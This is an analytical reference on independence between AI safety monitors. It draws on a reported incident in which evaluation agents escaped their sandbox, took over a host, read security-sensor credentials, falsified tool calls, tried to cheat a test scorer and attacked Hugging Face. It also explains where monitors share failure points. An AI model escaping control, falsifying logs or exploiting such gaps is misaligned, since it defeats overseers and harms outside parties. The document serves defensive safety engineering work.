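A missed attack is evidence about a monitor's miss rate only if the monitor was running at the time. This incident involved both layers that ran and missed the attack and layers that were never running, and the two kinds of failure need different remedies.

The evaluation ran without several safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products: the classifiers that flag dangerous cybersecurity requests, the usual instructions to the model, and auto-review, in which another model checks sensitive tool calls before they run. OpenAI had left these out to measure the models' full abilities. A single decision therefore removed all three safeguards, and an outsider who counted them as protection would have been wrong about all of them.

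OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe. This is probably true, but it is weak evidence that the classifiers would have detected the escape, because ExploitGym asks models to develop attacks. A classifier that flags attacks would also flag many agents that stayed within the rules. Auto-review looks more useful because it examines particular actions. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI does not report how often auto-review flagged permitted actions.

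Chain-of-thought monitoring was missing for a different reason. OpenAI had long monitored the reasoning of some models, but had concentrated on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research workloads such as this evaluation. The incident therefore provides no evidence of how well the monitor worked where it was running.

Some layers can't be placed in either group. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the machine that hosted its sandbox. OpenAI plans to install "additional" host sensors, which suggests that it already had some. But it does not say whether this machine had one, whether a sensor recorded the event, or whether any alert followed. Depending on the answers, the remedy could be a new sensor, a better rule or a better response.

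### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

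They report little about OpenAI's alerts. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material they reviewed dates from 7 July or later. Most of the investigation therefore covers days on which OpenAI reports no alert. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. METR has argued that a full investigation should cover active safeguards and whether planned countermeasures address the root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

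OpenAI supplied all the main records: about 1.2 million message-board entries, many of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues could request more data but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They initially received about 285 transcripts and asked for a more complete set. To check the final set, they took 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. This is a useful check on completeness, but OpenAI also provided the messages they sampled.

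The investigators' analysis also had a shared dependency. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but could not rule it out. A different model would have been a better check on this problem, though it would not have made up for missing records.

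The investigators also found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had falsified. All the examples they found were small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. Both statements could be true if OpenAI was describing other runs, or if its monitors read different logs from those it gave the investigators. The published accounts don't establish whether either explanation is correct. The answer matters for a developer like the invented one, whose layers A and B both read the transcript service, because false entries could cause errors in both.

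In an early account in July, OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, disagreed, concluding that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the test's automated scorer worked. Separate analysts can therefore reach a different conclusion even when the developer supplies the records, but they cannot replace records the developer never captured.

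Hugging Face's records provide a check that does not depend on OpenAI. According to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face staff recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs on an outside sandbox the agents had used, and matched them with the company's own platform logs. The 16 July disclosure came before the companies knew they were investigating the same incident. The later technical timeline is less independent, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem.

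### Would current monitoring have paged staff in time?

In August, OpenAI wrote that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the "initial relevant activity" and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The outside investigators did not test this claim.

The timing is plausible. The first confirmed disclosure of data from a Hugging Face machine was at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the page would have had to go out before 04:38 on 10 July. Agents did not post working Hugging Face credentials until later that morning, so the monitor would have had to react to something earlier, such as the new message board on 8 July or the unauthorised access on 9 July. OpenAI does not specify which activity it means.

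Such a monitor would have found plenty of evidence in the agents' written reasoning. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", according to Wijk and colleagues, and other agents were just as open about trying to cheat. More than 50 agents were using the board within a few hours of its first message, and a page about any one of them might have been enough. But the same monitor would have read similar reasoning each time, so these were not 50 independent chances at detection.

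The test is easier in hindsight because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after studying this incident. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour in past records. A monitor that does well on the incident it was developed from may still do badly on the next one, as the rule layer in Yang's study did on actions from unfamiliar areas.

OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor. The evaluation involved tens of thousands of agents, so even a 1% rate could have produced hundreds of false alarms for staff to sort through before they reached the real problem.

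Even if staff had been paged in time, they might not have stopped the agents. The security tool alerted them correctly on 27 June, and they let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's claim covers the route from capture to alert, but not the response. To support a claim about the whole layer, OpenAI would also have to show that staff would have recognised the danger and stopped the agents in time.

### How the remedies change the dependencies

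OpenAI's August plan includes several remedies for these weaknesses. Some add a layer where none existed, and others change what happens after an alert. Most also create a new dependency or leave an old one in place.

| Remedy | Dependency it reduces | Dependency it adds or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More host sensors | Monitors need transcripts less | Sensor credentials and software |
| Separate network controls | Isolation no longer rests on one boundary | Possibly shared rules, administrators or updates |
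| Common monitoring baseline | Coverage varies less between teams | Shared settings |
| Wider chain-of-thought monitoring | Research no longer relies mainly on infrastructure alerts | Transcripts and the monitoring model |
| 30-minute escalation | Uncertainty no longer lets activity continue | The paging system and the same responders |

A host sensor could have helped on 9 July regardless of what the agent wrote in its transcript. But on 19 July, agents read credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security tool, among other secrets. OpenAI describes no attempt to use these credentials. Adding more sensors of the same kind would increase coverage, but if their credentials give control over the sensors and are stored where agents can reach them, one theft could affect every sensor. OpenAI could reduce this risk by keeping the credentials where research machines cannot read them.

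The network plan puts one set of controls around each high-risk sandbox and another around the wider group of machines, so an agent that defeats the sandbox's controls should still meet the outer ones. OpenAI says multiple independent controls will also raise alerts about attempts to get around the restrictions, but it does not say whether these controls share administrators, an update system or an alert route. If one faulty update could weaken both sets of controls and disable their alerts, the two boundaries would provide much less protection than they appear to.

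The common baseline covers identities, networks and the systems that control the machines. As with other centralised logging, one bad setting could create the same gap everywhere. Wider chain-of-thought monitoring closes the most obvious gap, but it still depends on the transcript.

The 30-minute rule is the most direct response to the decision of 27 June, because OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they are still unsure about a serious alert. Under the new rule, the alert of 19 July would have led to a pause by 13:03, even if the notification had taken 30 minutes to arrive and staff had taken another 30 to decide. That would have been 100 minutes before agents read the store of secrets at 14:43.

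OpenAI describes the rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, so it may not cover alerts from other security tools. The rule's effect also depends heavily on what counts as a "false positive". The port sweep of 27 June was real, but staff might have called the alert false because the activity came from a hacking test, in which case the rule would have changed nothing. Staff need to ask whether the agent had permission for the specific action, not just whether they can explain it.

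OpenAI plans to add tripwires, which might include fake credentials that no agent has a legitimate reason to use. An alert from a tripwire would be harder to dismiss as a normal part of the test. OpenAI also plans to run automated probes that check whether controls are working, which could reveal a silent failure before an agent finds it.

OpenAI is also centralising its incident response. This could fix the problem from July, when leaders did not know what responders had learned about the message board. But it makes every layer depend more on one process, so a bad severity rule or an overloaded team could delay the response to alerts from any of them.

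The planned automatic stop for unanswered pages would not need a person to respond, but it would still need a working alert and a reliable way to stop the agents. OpenAI was also building tools to find and halt workloads by type, which depend on a complete list of what is running. After the incident, staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all workloads using the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version running. An automatic stop that used the same incomplete list would also have missed that version.

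## How to decide whether a layer earns separate credit

If OpenAI puts one set of network controls around each sandbox and another around the wider group of machines, it has to decide whether the second set is a new layer or only enlarges the first. Chemical and nuclear engineers make similar decisions under written rules. They give a layer credit when they count on it to reduce the risk of a particular accident. A layer earns separate credit if the rules allow them to count it in addition to the others.

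### Independent protection layers in chemical plants

Chemical companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s as a quick way to judge whether a plant has enough safeguards. An analyst starts with one scenario, such as a fuel tank that overflows because its level gauge has failed. The analyst estimates how often the gauge fails, then multiplies by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when needed:

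accident frequency = frequency of the initial failure × PFD1 × PFD2 × ...

If the gauge fails once in ten years and two safeguards each fail one time in ten, the tank should overflow about once in 1,000 years. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, so much of the method consists of rules about which safeguards qualify.

Primatech, a consultancy, says a layer must at minimum be effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer prevents the harm in a scenario when it works as designed, so a safeguard can qualify for one scenario but not another. An independent layer must work regardless of the event that started the scenario or its consequences.

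Analysts can easily miss a link between two events. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives the example of a heated water pipe in Houston that freezes if the power fails in cold weather. If the power fails once a year and freezing weather lasts one week a year, multiplying the two figures gives a frozen pipe about once in 50 years. But if freezing weather causes the power failure, the pipe could freeze every year.

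Bridges and Dowell, who helped create LOPA, write that companies break the independence rule only occasionally and usually by accident. One mistake is to count a single safety system as two. Suppose a system has two sensors, one logic unit and two valves, and either sensor can trigger a shutdown through either valve. If each sensor and valve fails 2% of the time and the logic unit fails 1% of the time, the system fails about 1.1% of the time, mostly because of the logic unit. An analyst who treats it as two separate systems, each with its own sensor, logic unit and valve, gets 0.24%. An AI developer would make the same mistake by counting layer C as two layers, a file monitor and a program monitor, when both use one host sensor.

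The rule also applies to people. An analyst may count a work group, such as an operations shift, only once in a scenario, even when naming two different members of it. If one on-call team answered the alerts from all five of the invented developer's layers, only one layer could earn credit under this rule.

According to Bridges and colleagues, the hardest rule to learn is that a layer includes everything that could stop it from working. A pressure relief valve, for example, often has valves on either side that staff close during maintenance. Company studies found that the relief valve itself failed on 0.1% to 2% of demands, but that staff had left a neighbouring valve closed 1% to 4% of the time, even when it was tagged as sealed open. The industry's guidance committee therefore set the failure probability of the whole arrangement at 10%, until a plant either installs a more reliable way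 to keep the path open or shows through independent audits that staff leave valves closed less than 0.5% of the time. Similarly, a monitor that misses 1% of events in tests, but that staff forget to switch on for 4% of high-risk runs, has a miss rate of about 5%.

A layer also loses its credit if the plant does not maintain it well enough to achieve the claimed reliability, or if it performs worse in the plant's own recorded tests than the handbook figure. Human responses need the same evidence, but Bridges and colleagues find that most companies have no programme for testing how staff respond to critical alarms.

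### Layers that share parts with the cause of the event

IEC 61511 is the process industry's standard for automatic safety systems. The UK guidance *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, written after the 2005 explosions at the Buncefield fuel depot, explains how to apply the standard when one part of a tank's ordinary control system could cause an overflow and another part might prevent it.

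Under the stricter approach, analysts give no credit to any part of the control system if a failure in that system started the event. Under the other, they can credit one layer that shares parts with the control system, but only up to a factor of ten, and they must show that the layer is independent enough of the original failure. For example, if an automatic gauge fails, analysts may be able to count an operator's response to a separate high-level alarm. If the event instead starts because the operator fails to stop the filling on time, they may have to exclude that operator's response to a later alarm.

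Operators sometimes set their own alarms to remind them that a tank is nearly full. These alarms earn no separate credit because they rely on the same person to act. Risk analysts may treat them as making the operator more reliable, but should check whether operators have started to wait for the reminder. An AI tool that summarises alerts for a developer's security analyst should be treated the same way, because it may make the analyst faster or more accurate, but every alert still passes through that one person.

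The guidance also limits credit for good past performance. Analysts must assume that a control system not meeting the standard will fail dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years), even if its records show fewer failures. An AI developer could apply a similar limit to an experimental monitor that has worked well for a few months.

### Protection systems in US nuclear plants

The NRC's General Design Criteria set minimum requirements for US nuclear power plants. A plant's protection system detects dangerous conditions and starts a shutdown, usually through several redundant channels. Criterion 22 covers the independence of these channels. Natural phenomena, normal operation, maintenance, testing and accidents must not make the channels lose their protective function, unless the applicant justifies the design on some other defined basis. Designers must also use diversity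 as far as practical.

Criterion 24 covers parts that the protection system shares with the control system, which runs the reactor from day to day. An NRC document explains that an engineer must assume a shared part has failed or that staff have taken it out of service. The remaining equipment must still meet all the protection system's requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. If it doesn't, the design does not meet the criterion, even if the remaining equipment would probably still shut the reactor down.

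This test is useful for AI sandboxes because the same device may both restrict an agent and report on it. Suppose the firewall that blocks outside connections also supplies layer D's records. If the firewall crashes and lets traffic through, the agent gains a route to the internet just as layer D stops receiving records. The remaining layers then have to provide adequate detection without layer D.

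Computers made independence harder to achieve because every channel may run the same program. The NRC (1997) review plan for reactor shutdown systems lists Criteria 22 and 24 alongside a policy on common-mode failures, in which several components of a digital system fail in the same way. Under this policy, applicants assume that a shared software fault disables the protection system during each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If nothing else would then perform the safety function, the plant needs a different backup that is unlikely to have the same fault. The backup may be of lower quality than the main system if it is good enough for the job.

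NUREG/CR-6303, a 1994 report for the NRC, gives a method for this analysis. Analysts divide the system into blocks and compare them in six respects: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. They assume that blocks without enough diversity fail together, then check whether the remaining blocks can deal with each accident. Layers A and B differ in signals because one reads the agent's reasoning and the other reads its tool calls. But they have little software diversity if both use the same model, and the same team may have built both.

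The NRC's separation requirements vary by facility. Its guidance for research reactors and other non-power facilities starts from the principle that most of them can pose an acceptably small risk even if the protection system is not separate from other systems. NUREG-1755, an NRC report, discusses replacing some requirements for redundancy, diversity and independence with an overall reliability goal. An AI developer that preferred such a goal would need a credible measurement of its joint miss rate, which is harder to get than a list of shared parts.

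### Scoring exposure to common causes

IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 is based, instead provides a checklist for estimating beta, the share of failures that have a common cause. Engineers use this checklist, found in Part 6, to score a system under eight headings, including physical separation, diversity, complexity, maintenance procedures, staff training and environmental conditions. A system earns points if, for example, its channels use separately routed cables, or if different people maintain the channels at different times. Points also depend on how much automatic self-testing can help.

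The total determines beta, which ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the logic unit and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. A second channel with a poor score therefore still helps, but less. If two sensors each fail 10% of the time, both fail at once 1.1% of the time when beta is 1% and 1.8% of the time when beta is 10%.

The headings would make a good checklist for an AI developer, but the points would not apply to AI monitors. Engineers chose them to score common causes of hardware failure in electronic equipment, so they cannot be used to estimate how often two language models misjudge the same action. In the study by Yang, one AI judge missed about half of what another missed, which is far more overlap than even the highest beta on this scale would imply.

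### A procedure for AI monitors

The following procedure applies these rules to AI monitors. It is this reference's own synthesis, not an existing standard.

1. Name the event and the deadline for useful detection. For example, an agent uses a cloud credential without permission and starts sending a large file to an outside server. If the transfer takes an hour, someone has to stop the agent within that hour.
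2. Confirm that each layer covers the event and was switched on. A layer needs a sensor that records this kind of event, an analysis stage that can recognise it, and a response that can arrive before the deadline. It also has to be running on the workload in question.
3. Compare the remaining layers, two at a time, and list everything they share.
4. Record a verdict for each cause of failure, with the evidence for it.

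The deadline applies to the whole process, from capturing the record to responding to the alert. Suppose layer E receives its records 20 minutes late and applies its rule once an hour. Its alert could arrive 80 minutes after the agent first used the credential, after the transfer had finished. Layer E would then earn no credit for this event, although it could still earn credit for a slower one.

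Evidence that a layer was switched on has to come from the run itself. A list of the company's safeguards is not enough, because some may be off during a given run. OpenAI, for example, left several out of the ExploitGym evaluation. Bridges and colleagues describe chemical plants that run a dummy batch before a dangerous reaction to check that the cooling and controls work. An AI developer could similarly plant a harmless event just before a high-risk evaluation to check that its monitors and logs work.

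For the third step, the developer compares layers under five headings.

| What to compare | What would cost two layers separate credit against some cause |
|---|---|
| Capture points | One sensor or transcript supplies both |
| Infrastructure | Both need the same network, database, clock or deployment system |
| Administrators and credentials | One person, account or key can disable both |
| Inputs and models | Both use the same base model, prompt or list of expected threats |
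| Response | Both send alerts through one router, or one team decides what to do |

Under each heading, the developer identifies a particular cause of failure and gives one of four verdicts. Two layers earn separate credit if the cause would make at most one of them fail, and share one credit if it could make both fail. A layer that failed the second step earns no credit. If nobody knows whether the cause affects both layers, the verdict is "unproven", and the developer should treat the credit as shared until it has evidence, so that it can't gain credit by not investigating.

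Engineers can use the developer's fault tree to find many of the parts that layers share, but they also need interviews and access records because the tree may not show that one administrator can disable two monitors.

This takes a lot of work, so the developer should save it for a few serious events. Some of LOPA's originators expected companies to use the method on 1% to 5% of the scenarios they identified. Many companies now use it on far more, and Bridges and colleagues complain that this takes time away from finding scenarios nobody has thought of.

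### The verdict on the five-layer example

Suppose all five of the hypothetical developer's layers were running when the agent used the credential and started sending the file, and each could have led to a response within the hour. Layers A and B use the same model, and one on-call team receives every alert.

| Cause of failure | Layers that share one credit | Layers that could still lead to a response |
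|---|---|---|
| Loss of transcripts | A and B | C, D and E |
| Loss of the log store | C, D and E | A and B |
| Failure of the alert router | All five | None |
| A weakness in the model used by A and B | A and B | C, D and E |
| The agent takes over the machine it runs on | None, since only C's sensor is there | A, B, D and E |
| The team wrongly decides that the activity is allowed | All five | None |
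| A faulty software update | Unproven | Unknown |

The table is more useful than a count of "five independent monitors" because it shows that every layer depends on the router and on the team's judgement. The developer should also find out which layers receive updates from the same system, because the last row could be as bad as the third.

A single total would hide most of this. If the developer counts its five monitors as five layers, readers will not know that the router can stop them all. If it counts them as one layer, readers will not know that the monitors can cover for one another when a database fails. An average would be worse, because it would not correspond to any possible failure.

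Judging by the total can also favor the wrong changes. Giving layer D its own alert route would help far more than adding a sixth monitor on the same router, but only the added monitor would raise the total from five to six. If a different team received layer D's alerts and could stop the agent without asking the first team, the sixth row would improve as well.

Combining the credits into one probability can also compound their errors. Bridges and colleagues say that each number in a LOPA calculation is typically uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. These errors might cancel out if they were independent, but the same management runs every layer, so failure rates tend to rise or fall together. If three layers independently miss 10% of events each, all three miss 0.1% of events. If poor maintenance triples each layer's miss rate, all three miss 2.7%, or 27 times as many.

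According to the paper, applicants for nuclear reactor licences calculated that a core would melt about once in a million years of operation. The paper counts five published meltdowns in about 9,000 years of operation worldwide, or one every 1,800 years. The comparison is rough because it combines reactors of very different designs, but the observed rate is more than 500 times the calculated one. The paper treats any calculated accident frequency below about once in 10,000 years as meaningless, because errors by the people who operate and maintain every layer probably outweigh everything else. It recommends relying on comparisons between possible safeguards rather than on the totals. For the hypothetical developer, the calculations are therefore better for choosing between a sixth monitor and a second alert route than for proving that only one event in 100,000 goes undetected.

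### Hard cases

Suppose layer A runs one model twice over the same chain of thought, once with a prompt about stolen credentials and once with a prompt about sabotage. The sabotage prompt earns no credit for the credential event because it does not cover that event. If both prompts were about credentials but worded differently, the second would earn separate credit against the possibility that the first was badly worded. The two would still share one credit against an outage at the model's provider, missing transcripts and any weakness in the model.

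Training the model further for one of the tasks, or giving it different reference documents, may not remove a shared weakness. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, argue that developers need to explore whether the underlying model's limitations could affect both versions in the same way. They also expect two different models trained on the same data to have similar limitations. Replacing one copy with another company's model would earn separate credit against an outage at the first provider, but protection against shared weaknesses should be treated as unproven until the developer has tested the pair. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, have little doubt that using diverse components improves reliability overall, but find it very difficult to show that diversity helps in a particular case.

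A live monitor and a later review of the same log are easier to judge because separate credit usually depends on whether the review happens before the deadline. A review the next morning earns no credit for a theft that takes an hour. It can earn credit for a slower event, such as an agent introducing small faults into a program over several weeks. Even then, the review and the live monitor share one credit against missing or altered log records. If both follow the same mistaken rule about what agents may do, they also share one credit against that mistake.

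Analysts can also use the review to find and correct some of the live monitor's misses by examining a sample of the records it passed as harmless. The UK fuel-storage guidance treats a similar cross-check either as part of a protection layer or as a reason to expect fewer initial errors. When the deadline is short, the developer should use the review as evidence about the live monitor's miss rate and not count it as another layer.

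A backup copy of a log earns credit for detection only if layers C, D and E can switch to it in time to meet the deadline. Even then, the credit belongs to the storage arrangement, since there are still only three monitors.

A report from an outside victim depends on almost none of the developer's systems, so Hugging Face's alarm in July 2026 would score well under every heading in the comparison. But if the event is an agent breaking into another company, the alarm fails the second step of the procedure because it comes too late to prevent the break-in. OpenAI also could not have tested Hugging Face's monitors and had no control over whether Hugging Face maintained them.

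An outside report could earn credit, however, if an attack continues for several days or spreads to a second company, because the report might then arrive in time to prevent further harm. The developer would need a well-publicised contact address, staff who read the messages at all hours, and records that let them quickly link a report to an agent. The developer can test all of these, but it still should not assume that every victim would notice an attack and know whom to contact, since Hugging Face did not know whom to contact at first.

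### Rules made for equipment

No developer can make its layers fully independent, because the same company pays for all of them, the same executives decide how much risk to accept, and the engineers who build them read many of the same papers. Bridges and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in chemical plants, where every layer ultimately depends on the same management. A strict reader might conclude that no two layers ever deserve separate credit.

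The established rules are less strict than that. LOPA allows two control loops in one cabinet to share the backplane, the board that their cards plug into, as long as everything else is separate. The UK guidance allows a layer to share some parts but limits its credit, and Criterion 24 accepts shared parts if the protection system meets its requirements without them. These limits are partly matters of judgement, but they are useful because they make engineers state what the layers share and what happens if a shared part fails. The invented developer's table is useful for the same reason. It lists the causes that could stop both layer A and layer D, and an auditor could show that a row is wrong, though the table does not prove that the two layers are independent.

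The objection is stronger for causes that nobody has listed, because a table with seven rows doesn't cover an eighth cause. Chemical and nuclear engineers have decades of accident records to draw on, whereas AI developers have only a few published incidents. Diverse layers may still help, but the developer cannot claim separate credit against causes it is unable to identify.

An agent's behaviour may change with training or with what it can find out about its monitors. This can change the joint miss rate, the share of harmful actions that every layer misses, even if the layers stay the same. Suppose two layers both miss one kind of action, which makes up 1% of an agent's harmful actions, and at least one of them catches every other harmful action. Their joint miss rate is 1%. If a newer version of the agent uses that kind of action for half of its harmful actions, the joint miss rate becomes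 50%. This could happen even if the agent knew nothing about the monitors, since training could favour the action simply because nobody had stopped it.

An agent could also cause two of the failures in the table at once, for example by taking over its machine and overloading the log store. Rules that consider one failure at a time do not cover this. The developer would need to treat the agent as a common cause and ask which layers it could affect with its access.

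Security engineers partly solve this by designing a system against a stated "design basis threat", a description of the attackers it has to withstand, much as nuclear engineers design a plant to withstand a stated earthquake or flood. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss using this approach for AI, but warn that listing enough events to cover the possibilities may be difficult. A developer could still write down the kind of agent each verdict assumes, including its access, its tools and what it can learn about the monitors. The verdict would then expire when the developer deployed a more capable model or gave the agent more access. Bloomfield and Rushby also want AI-based checkers to be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor, which a developer would have to show again for each new agent. These steps would only cover changes the developer makes deliberately. An agent could also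 become better at avoiding detection during training, and the old verdict would stop applying before anyone noticed.

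## How to test whether layers fail together

One row of the invented developer's table is still unproven because nobody knows which layers receive their software updates from the same system. The other rows could also be wrong, since they rest on diagrams, interviews and access records. Engineers can check all the rows by breaking a shared component on purpose to see which layers stop reporting, or by running every layer on the same events, with everything working, to see which events they all miss.

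Both tests use seeded events, which are harmless events that the developer inserts to see which layers detect them. US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose true results they do not know. The invented developer could have a test agent use a decoy credential, which opens nothing, and send a file of random data to an outside server that the developer owns.

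### Breaking a shared component on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately breaking a component to see how the rest of the system behaves. To test the log store, the developer's engineers would take these steps.

1. Write down a prediction. According to the fault tree, layers C, D and E should fall silent, layers A and B should still alert, and the program that checks for heartbeats should page someone within three minutes.
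2. Choose a safe setting. A copy of the system is safest if it matches the real one in size and settings. (OpenAI's telemetry fault in 2024 did not appear in its test cluster, which was too small.) Before testing on the live system, engineers should pause high-risk agents, which would otherwise run with fewer monitors.
3. Insert seeded events while everything works. If layer D stays silent at this point, its silence later will reveal nothing about the log store.
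4. Disable the log store and insert more seeded events. For each layer, record whether an alert reached a person who could act, and how long it took.
5. Record when someone noticed that the log store was down. The on-call staff should not know when the test will happen, but someone who does know should be ready to end it.
6. Restore the log store and insert events again. FirstEnergy's server restarted with its alarm software still frozen, so a component that is back online may still not work.

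The engineers then repeat the test for the other shared components. Their results might look like this:

| Component disabled | Expected alerts | Actual alerts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript service | C, D and E | C, D and E | The fault tree is right |
| Log store | A and B | A only | Layer B looks up earlier tool calls in the log store |
| Alert router | None, but a page about the outage | None, and no page for two hours | The page goes through the router |

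The second row matters because, if layer B needs the log store, no layer will raise an alert when the log store is down and layer A misses. That raises the joint miss rate from 0.53% to about 0.62%. The third row is worse, because a router failure that nobody notices can last for days.

This kind of test needs few events. Layer D misses 10% of events even when it works, so one missed event means little, but it would miss five unrelated events in a row only once in 100,000 tries. The engineers need to make the log store fail in several ways, since a clean shutdown is probably the easiest failure to notice. Microsoft's collection program, for example, kept gathering records after its uploads had stalled. A fair test would therefore include one case where the log store accepts records and then drops them, and another where it delivers them an hour late.

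A setting can be a shared component too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of harmful content, so flagged messages never reached a reviewer. A single seeded test message from a contractor's account would have exposed both gaps. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, and a model it later ran over them marked 1,197 as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

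Engineers can test the response team by overloading it in a drill, since they can't switch it off. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. At that rate, clearing them would take almost two years, though the staff could presumably work faster in an emergency. In a drill, the developer could give its staff a large batch of flags with one serious test event hidden among them, and time how long they take to find it.

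### Recording every hit and miss

The developer needs a joint-miss table to find events that working monitors miss together, because fault injection doesn't reveal them. The table has a row for each seeded event and a column for each layer.

Before the test, the developer has to define a hit. The best definition is an alert that reaches someone able to act before the deadline, but the developer may want to record separately whether the analysis stage flagged the event. It should also decide how to score a referral to human review, since that choice changed several of Yang's conclusions. If a layer was not running, staff should mark its cell as "not running" instead of as a miss. Staff then run every event through every layer, with each layer configured as it is for real work, and record the version of each AI model that responds.

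Each layer's average is not enough. In this invented example, layers A and D each miss 30 of 300 events in both tests:

| Result | Test with little overlap | Test with heavy overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers detect the event | 243 | 261 |
| Only A misses | 27 | 9 |
| Only D misses | 27 | 9 |
| Both miss | 3 | 21 |

A developer that published only the averages would report a 10% miss rate for each layer in both cases, although the joint miss rate is 1% in one and 7% in the other.

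Keeping the individual rows helps engineers find the cause of joint misses. If 18 of the 21 joint misses were on one newly installed group of machines, the cause is probably missing capture software rather than poor judgement by both monitors. The developer can also use the rows to calculate how any combination of layers would have performed, including under a rule that requires two of them to agree. Once engineers have used the rows to improve a monitor, they need new events to measure it again.

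### How many events the test needs

Suppose the layers jointly miss none of the n seeded events. The joint miss rate could still be above zero, and the usual way to express this is a 95% upper bound, the rate at which a result this good would happen only 5% of the time. If p is the joint miss rate, the chance of n events with no joint miss is (1 − p)^n, so the bound is the value of p for which:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

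For large n, this is close to 3 divided by n.

| Events, with no joint misses | 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The last row is the figure the invented developer gets by multiplying its five layers' miss rates. Few developers could run 300,000 realistic tests, so anyone who quotes a rate that low almost certainly got it by multiplying rather than measuring.

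A few hundred events can also produce no joint misses by luck. If the true joint miss rate were 0.53%, as the developer's fault tree suggests, 300 events would produce none about one time in five. In one of Yang's three sets of actions, the rule layer had no joint misses with any of the AI judges across 129 dangerous actions, but a sample that small can't rule out a joint miss rate as high as about 2.3%. Yang therefore gave only lower bounds on how many independent layers each of those pairs was worth, ranging from 1.39 to 1.56.

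The formula assumes that the events are independent draws from the kind of event the developer cares about. Engineers can easily break this assumption by writing ten events and making 30 small variations of each. If the layers always treat the variations of an event alike, the developer has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

Timing matters too, because 300 events inserted on one quiet afternoon will probably not coincide with a router outage. The developer can spread the events over many months, or measure outages separately and include them in the fault tree.

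### Why finding no correlation is weak evidence

In the test with little overlap, layer D missed three of the 30 events that layer A missed. That 10% matches D's usual miss rate, as we would expect if the two layers failed independently. But 30 events are too few to show that they do. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%, so D could still be more than twice as likely as usual to miss an event that A has missed.

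An ordinary significance test would not help much, because it assumes the layers are independent and rejects this only if the data clearly contradict it. With 300 events, even six joint misses, twice the expected number, would not be significant at the usual 5% level. A developer could therefore report "no significant correlation" simply because it tested too few events, and this result becomes more likely the fewer it tests.

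An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first sets the most dependence it could tolerate, such as D missing 20% of the events A misses. The test assumes the dependence is at least that strong, and the layers pass only if the data contradict this assumption. If A misses 50 events, the pair passes only if D misses five or fewer of them.

This takes many more events. If layer A misses 10% of events, it takes about 500 seeded events to get 50 misses, and even then a truly independent pair would pass only about 62% of the time. With 1,000 events, the pair would pass about 88% of the time. None of Yang's four rule-and-judge pairs passed the stricter of the study's two equivalence tests, and three had too little data to pass it even if their misses had looked perfectly independent.

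The developer has to choose the limit before it sees the data, and the limit should depend on how much harm a joint miss could do. A system that passes the test above could still have a joint miss rate of almost 2% instead of 1%. That might be acceptable for a minor policy violation but not for an agent that can copy a model out of the company.

Sometimes the developer can measure the joint miss rate directly, without showing that its layers are independent. If at least one layer catches each of 3,000 varied events, the joint miss rate for events like those is probably below 0.1%, however strongly the layers' misses are correlated. Independence matters when the developer wants to claim a lower rate than it has measured, or to predict how well a new combination of layers would perform.

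### Estimating unseen incidents from overlap

Developers also want to know how many real incidents their monitors have missed. They know how many seeded events they planted, but they don't have a complete list of real incidents. Capture-recapture estimates the total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count animals. For example, they mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch has marks.

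Suppose detector A finds 40 real incidents in a year, detector B finds 30, and 24 incidents appear on both lists. B found 24 of A's 40, or 60%. If B is equally good at finding the incidents that A missed, then B's 30 incidents are 60% of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

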